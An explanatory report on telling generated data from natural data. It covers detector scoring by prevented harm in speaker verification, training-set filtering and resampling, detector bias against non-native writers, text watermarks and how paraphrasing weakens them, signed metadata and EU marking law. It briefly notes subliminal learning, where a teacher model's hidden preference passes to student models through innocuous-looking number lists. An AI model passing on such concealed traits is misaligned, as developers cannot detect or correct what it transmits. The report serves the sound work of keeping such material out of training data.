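Synthetic evidence can also cause harm when no one intends to deceive. Arthur and Schwartz discuss a 2021 collection of generated chest X-rays, many of them labeled "no finding". In one, branching filaments fill the space where the lungs should be. The label only means that none of 14 conditions is present, but a developer could easily read it as "healthy" and train a diagnostic model to treat such images as examples of healthy lungs. When generated data comes to be treated as authentic without anyone noticing, Arthur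 and Schwartz call it *ground truth drift*. Unlike model collapse, it can happen in a single round of training.

### Whether an item is generated and whether it is harmful

A forgery detector estimates P(generated | x), the probability that item x came from a generator. The operator of a model f needs to know something else, which one can write as

H(x, f) = expected loss if f uses x − expected loss if f does not use x.

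For a finished model, not using x might mean asking the user for another picture. For a model in training, the comparison is between training with x and training without it. A positive H means using x makes things worse. H can be positive or negative for both generated and natural items.

| | Harmful to the model's task | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | A swapped face that a bank's software accepts | A generated dog that a captioning model describes correctly |
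| Natural | A thief's recording of a customer's real voice, played to the bank's software | An ordinary photograph of a dog |

The recorded voice is a *replay attack*, one of four ways to deceive speaker verification that *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) lists. Another is impersonation, in which a person imitates the customer. Neither involves a generative model, so software that looks only for traces of a generator has nothing to find. Natural training data can be harmful too. A hospital may correctly label a badly distorted but real X-ray "no finding", and that label can mislead a developer just as it can with a generated X-ray.

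Blocking all generated data can be wasteful. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, LLaVA-v1.5 answered 90% of one set of questions correctly for photographs and 84% for generated copies. A perfect detector that blocked all the copies would have prevented the additional errors, but the user would have lost about 15 correct answers for each one prevented.

The origin of an item matters more when the correct answer depends on it, as with the question "Is the customer in front of the camera?" A model can describe a generated picture perfectly and still lead to a wrong conclusion. For such questions, a forgery detector addresses much of the problem if it works on the kind of fakes being used.

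H also depends on the model. For example, number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls mainly affect student models that share its base model. A score based on the item alone, such as "92% likely to be AI-generated", therefore can't accurately measure harm for every model that might use the item.

### Scoring a detector by the harm it prevents

Speaker verification research has come closest to judging detectors by their effect on a model. Speaker verification software compares a voice with recordings of the real customer. A listening test can show whether a synthetic voice could deceive the person who answers the phone, but not whether an automated service would accept it. A voice that sounds slightly robotic might still match the features the software compares, while one that sounds natural might match them poorly. Researchers therefore have to test synthetic speech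 on the verifier as well as on listeners.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a public challenge with two tracks. One scores detectors alone, by how well they separate real from fake speech. The other scores a detector combined with a speaker verifier. Contributors developed the fake voices using other detection models as practice targets, and the challenge included adversarial attacks for the first time. The attacks significantly compromised the organisers' baseline systems, but the participants' systems did substantially better.

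A combined system can make three kinds of error, so its expected cost has the form

cost = c_1 · P(customer rejected) + c_2 · P(other person accepted) + c_3 · P(fake voice accepted).

Each weight c combines how often that kind of caller occurs with how serious the error is. Suppose thieves submit 1,000 fake voices, and the verifier alone would reject 900 of them because they don't sound enough like the customer. Detector A catches those 900 and misses the other 100. Detector B catches only 80 fakes, all among the 100 the verifier would accept.

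| | Fakes detected | Fakes accepted by the combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | | 100 |
| With detector A | 900 | 100 |
| With detector B | 80 | 20 |

If the two detectors reject equally few real customers, A scores far better when each is tested on its own, because it detects 90% of fakes and B detects 8%. But A stops none of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, while B stops four-fifths of them. Real detectors are unlikely to differ this sharply, but the example shows why a good score on the first track doesn't guarantee one on the second.

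The distinction would matter much less if a detector caught almost every fake. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) claims this for Neural Defend's audio detector, reporting an equal error rate of 0.14% on the first track of ASVspoof 5. The test covered 16 kinds of attack absent from the challenge's training set and 12 recording and transmission conditions, including real telephones. But the figure comes from the vendor, and the attacks date from 2024 or earlier. Image detectors have often done much worse on generators released after the detectors were trained.

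Some researchers also train for the combined task. *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) optimises the detector and the verifier together and tests them only on the combined track. *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) uses one system to separate the customer, other people and fakes. Its three groups still overlapped on ASVspoof 5, especially for several adversarial attacks and the MaryTTS speech synthesiser. The study suggests that these fakes may have fewer of the usual traces or add cues that resemble the features that identify a speaker.

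These systems come close to what a model's operator needs, because a fake counts as harmful when it leads the combined system to a wrong decision. The approach is practical for speaker verification partly because every attempt has a clear right answer and a test takes only a moment. To score a captioning model in a similar way, an evaluator would compare its errors with and without the detector and count the correct captions lost when the detector blocks a harmless picture.

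The equivalent test for training data is to train one model on all the data and another on only the items the detector accepts, then compare them on natural data. This takes far more computation than scoring a detector on labelled examples. The result may also no longer hold when the developer changes the model, even if the generators and the detector stay the same.

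## Filtering and marking generated data in training sets

Few developers can afford to train two large models to compare filters, but anyone can estimate what a filter will remove. For example, a crawl of one million pages might be 10% synthetic, which is close to the estimate by Bestvater and colleagues for English pages. A detector that catches 95% of the synthetic pages and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones would remove 95,000 synthetic pages and 9,000 human ones.

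| | In the crawl | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pages | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Human pages | 900,000 | 9,000 | 891,000 |

About 0.6% of the remaining pages are synthetic. In general, if the detector catches a share c of the synthetic pages and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, then

odds of synthetic after filtering = odds before · (1 − c) / (1 − f)

This detector divides the odds that a page is synthetic by about 20, whatever the starting share of synthetic pages. The lower that share, the larger the fraction of discarded pages that are human. If only 1% of the crawl is synthetic, the filter removes 9,500 synthetic pages and 9,900 human ones. A developer who already favours well-linked sites, which have less synthetic text, gains less from a filter but still loses about as many human pages.

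Detectors are also less accurate on unfamiliar text. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained a detector on texts from 27 language models. It classified 94.8% of similar texts correctly, but only 86.1% when both the subjects and the generator were new to it. If it misclassified about 14% of both synthetic and human pages, it would remove 86,000 synthetic and 126,000 human pages from the crawl in the table, and 1.8% of the remaining pages would be synthetic.

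### Human writing that looks generated

Detectors mistake some kinds of human writing for AI text more often than others, so filtering can change the mix of subjects and writers in a training set. Losing 9,000 human pages at random would hardly matter, because the mix would stay the same. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61.2% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with 5.2% of the American ones. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, which had lower perplexity than the others.

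Liang and colleagues suspected that a limited vocabulary made the TOEFL essays predictable, and tested this by having ChatGPT change the word choices. The share of TOEFL essays flagged fell to 11.8% after ChatGPT made them sound more like a native speaker's, while the share of American essays flagged rose to 56.7% after it simplified them. A developer who filtered the TOEFL essays with these detectors would have discarded most of the human-written originals and kept most of the ChatGPT-edited versions.

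The samples were small, all the TOEFL essays came from one Chinese education forum, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. Current detectors may do much better, but the newer accuracy figures from Drayson and colleagues don't show whether they do, because those figures don't separate native from non-native writers.

Even a much weaker bias would make a small group's writing rarer in the data. If 2% of the human pages come from one group of writers, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's, the group's share of the human pages falls from 2% to 1.8%. The overall rate of false flags rises only from 1% to 1.2%, so a developer who checks only the average would probably not notice. With the error rate on the TOEFL essays, the group's share would fall to 0.8%.

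Developers can check how often a detector mistakes human writing for generated text by running it on pages archived before ChatGPT's release. Chatbots can't have written those pages, so nearly every flag is a mistake. Developers can count the flags separately for each dialect, subject or type of site. This check won't reveal new mistakes that arise as human writing changes, for instance because people pick up phrases from chatbots.

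### Resampling instead of deleting

A filter with a cut-off treats a page that barely exceeds it like one that the detector is sure about. Drayson and colleagues use the detector's scores to decide how often each page appears in the training set. If q_i is the detector's estimate of the probability that page i is generated, the chance of picking that page in each draw is

w_i = (1 − q_i)^b / Σ_j (1 − q_j)^b

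Their detector leaned towards calling text generated, and they set b from its best cut-off, 0.867, to compensate:

b = 1 + 0.867 / (1 − 0.867) ≈ 7.5

They then draw 1.5 times as many pages as the pool contains. The same page can come up again, but at most ten times.

Because the exponent is so large, a page with a score of 0.1 is about 84 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0.5. The weights also affect human pages that an ordinary filter would keep. If two human pages have scores of 0.05 and 0.3, both are far below the cut-off, but resampling picks the second only a tenth as often. If the detector gives higher scores to non-native writers, resampling could remove more of their writing than deletion would.

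To test the method, Drayson and colleagues ran a loop like Shumailov and colleagues' OPT-125m experiment, again on WikiText-2, but with two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They began with pure replacement. After nine rounds, GPT-2's perplexity had risen from 29 to 48 when it sampled each token from the 50 most probable, and to 78 with beam search. This supports the suspicion that beam search exaggerated the decline in the OPT-125m experiment.

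They then mixed the sources without labeling the human texts for the training software. The table gives perplexity on real articles for models trained on a pool that, from the second round on, was one-third human text. The rest came from the latest model and earlier ones.

| Model and way of drawing tokens | First model | After nine rounds, whole pool | After nine rounds, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
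| GPT-2, 50 most probable tokens | 29.2 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| GPT-2, full distribution | 29.3 | 31.8 | 29.7 |
| SmolLM2, 50 most probable tokens | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| SmolLM2, temperature 0.9 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 13.6 |

The human text had already prevented most of the damage, and resampling removed most of what was left.

When half of the pool was human text, resampling did better than a perfect filter that kept only that half. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But the resampled set was 1.5 times the size of the pool, or three times the size of its human half. Each model went through its data only once, so the models trained on the resampled set may have done better because they saw many human pages several times. A fair test would train the human-only model for just as long.

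The models had only 117 million and 360 million parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them instead of training them from scratch. Text from the unfiltered models also became easier to detect over time as it became less humanlike. Generators on the web are getting better, which probably makes their text harder to detect.

### Pages that people wrote and AI edited

The calculations so far leave out text written partly by a person and partly by AI. A filter may discard both an article written from a one-line prompt and an eyewitness report that a chatbot has tidied up.

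Losing the report can do much more harm to a training set than losing the article, because the report may contain facts that appear nowhere else, while a generator can always produce another article from a prompt. Suppose half of the 100,000 synthetic pages in the first example are edited human drafts. The filter removes 47,500 of them, plus the 9,000 human pages it wrongly flags, so 54% of the pages it discards contain human content.

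Van Nuenen found that chatbot editing makes the style of human writing more uniform, so keeping all edited pages may also be a mistake. Developers have good reason to keep these pages if they want a model to learn facts, but to drop them if they want it to learn how people write. A single "AI-generated" score doesn't help them make this choice.

Scoring each paragraph separately helps when a chatbot has added whole paragraphs to a person's text, but not when it has changed a few words in every sentence. Each synthetic document used by Drayson and colleagues consisted of 256 tokens of a real article followed by 256 from the model. Results on such documents may not carry over to text in which human and generated words alternate throughout.

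### How a text watermark works

A detector can only estimate a text's origin from its style, whereas a *watermark* is a signal that the generator adds to the text and software can test for. Liang and colleagues recommend watermarking as a possible alternative to perplexity and cite several designs, including one by Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023).

Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to select half of the vocabulary in a way that looks random. These tokens are "green". It adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, then draws the next token as usual. If the green tokens had a total probability p before, they now have

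p′ = p · e^δ / (p · e^δ + 1 − p)

With δ = 2, green tokens that had a total probability of 50% rise to 88%. But if the model gives 99% probability to a token that isn't green, the green tokens' total rises only from 1% to 7%. The watermark is therefore weak where few next tokens are plausible, as in computer code or quotations. Chatbot training weakens it further by reducing their number.

Anyone with the key can count the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens. An ordinary text should contain about T/2, and the test measures how far the count exceeds this:

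z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

For 150 green tokens out of 200, z is 7.1. About one in 30,000 ordinary texts exceeds z = 4. A developer who used this cut-off on the 900,000 human pages in the example would wrongly remove about 30 of them, instead of 9,000. Because the green tokens are practically random, a writer with a small vocabulary is no more likely to be flagged than anyone else, unless the text repeats pairs of words. A repeated pair always gives the same result, so the test should count each pair only once.

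Paraphrasing weakens the signal because whether a token is green depends on the token before it. If a paraphrase leaves only 30% of the pairs of adjacent tokens intact, the expected number of green tokens in the 200-token text falls from 150 to 115, and the z-score of 2.1 is too low to flag the text. A 1,000-token text with the same share of intact pairs would still have a z-score of 4.7, so long pages are harder to disguise than short comments.

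Filtering by watermark also misses text from generators that don't use one. People who run an open model themselves can often switch off a watermark that the surrounding software adds. Suppose 10% of the pages in a crawl are synthetic, 70% of those come from generators with a watermark, and the test still recognises 80% of the watermarked pages after editing. Filtering then lowers the synthetic share only to 4.7%. It discards hardly any human text, though, so it could be a useful first step before a more error-prone detector.

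Each provider has its own key, so a developer has to run a separate test for each provider. If a developer runs 100 providers' tests on every page, the chance of wrongly flagging a human-written page rises from 1 in 30,000 for one test to about 1 in 300 for all of them. A stricter cut-off would fix this but would miss more short or edited texts.

### What signed metadata record

*Metadata* are information stored with a file, such as the date of a photograph. To sign them, the provider's software computes a short code from the file and a statement like "generated by AI", then encrypts that code with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the provider made the statement and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that the statement is true.

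Marking generated files in their metadata gives almost no false flags, but the mark is easy to lose. A screenshot contains the picture without its metadata, and many programs drop metadata when they save a file. Copying a chatbot's answer into a web page transfers only the words. A file without the mark may therefore have been made by a person, or it may be a generated file that has lost its mark.

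Researchers have proposed using watermarks to keep synthetic data out of training sets, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. There seems to be no public evidence that any large developer does this. A company could start by filtering out its own output, since it has the watermark key and doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

### The marking duty in EU law

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and is detectable as artificially generated or manipulated, according to the European Commission. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". The article exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's material, so some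 of the mixed text described above may legally carry no mark.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, gave providers whose systems were on the market before that date until 2 December 2026 to comply.

According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, providers don't have to mark content that was generated and made available before 2 August 2026. Systems in the transition period could add four more months of unmarked output. The law therefore doesn't cover most of the synthetic pages in every web study this subject relies on, and developers will still need other ways to find them.

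A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how providers can comply. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, summarises its main measures:

- Providers add both signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Keeping fingerprints or logs of the output is optional.
- Their systems preserve existing metadata, as far as technically feasible, when they transform someone else's content, and their terms of use forbid users from removing marks intentionally.
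- They offer the public a free way to detect their marks, which can be software, an online service or an open specification.
- By 2 February 2027, they make their detection tools work together, for example by adding a public signpost to the content that shows which tool to use.

The last measure could spare developers from running every provider's test on every page. Whether the free tools will be useful for filtering depends on their form. Developers could use software or an open specification to check billions of pages, but probably not an online service built for journalists who check one picture at a time.

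IPTC also points out that no existing technique meets all four of the law's criteria. This is partly why the code requires two kinds of mark, since a watermark may survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata.

According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for providers by 18 November 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Not all of the signatories provide generators, because companies that only make marking or detection tools can sign too. Providers that don't sign must still mark their output and show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission says that signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but according to the preamble to the July regulation, such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity.

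The law's main purpose is to keep people from being deceived. It requires providers to mark what their systems produce, but it doesn't require anyone to look for those marks when collecting training data. It also can't ensure that text is marked when someone runs an open model privately, although the law firm PLMJ notes that the code recommends building watermarks into the model itself.

### Old archives, licensed text and records of output

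Developers can avoid much of the detection problem by using text from before chatbots. The date an archive stored a page is more reliable than the date printed on it, because a site owner can rewrite an old article with a chatbot and leave the printed date unchanged. Common Crawl's snapshots from 2021 can't contain ChatGPT text, and they include writing by non-native speakers and writing in unusual styles that a detector might remove. They do contain some output from earlier generators, such as machine translation.

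A model trained only on these old snapshots would know nothing about later events, software or slang. The supply is also fixed, so its share of a growing dataset falls every year. Old archives are better for preserving rare cases and testing detectors than for replacing new data. The theory of accumulation also supports continuing to add new natural text.

Developers can buy newer human text from publishers or pay people to write it. A contract can forbid the use of chatbots and require the seller to keep drafts. But a publisher may not know which of its writers used a chatbot, and a freelancer paid by the word has a reason to hide having used one. Licensed text also costs more than crawled text and covers fewer kinds of writers, since few companies sell the writing of people who post on small forums. It makes the most sense where accuracy matters more than volume, as in a test set or a specialised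 medical collection.

The third alternative is to record what each model produced. PLMJ reports that the code of practice describes logging as better suited to text, fingerprinting as better suited to images and audio, and neither as sufficient on its own. A provider could store its chatbot's answers, or short codes computed from them, and let developers check whether a page matches. A match identifies the model that produced the text, which a typical detector does not do. This matters for subliminal learning, where the risk depends on whether the generator and the new model share a base model.

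Exact matching fails when someone changes a few words. Krishna and colleagues (2023), whom Liang and colleagues cite, found that searching a log of a model's output is an effective defence against paraphrasing, because the search can look for similar meaning instead of the same words. When used to filter training data, however, such a search could also flag human writing. If a person has a chatbot polish an essay, the log contains a text with the same meaning as the human original. Dates would help if an archive had stored the essay before the chatbot edited it. Privacy is another obstacle, since users may not want a company to keep everything a chatbot wrote for them.

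Records work much better for data that developers generate themselves. A developer can store the model's name and version, the prompt and the sampling settings with every example with almost no extra effort. If a tester later finds that the model had an unwanted trait, the developer can find and remove everything it generated, including examples that look harmless, something no detector could do from the text alone.
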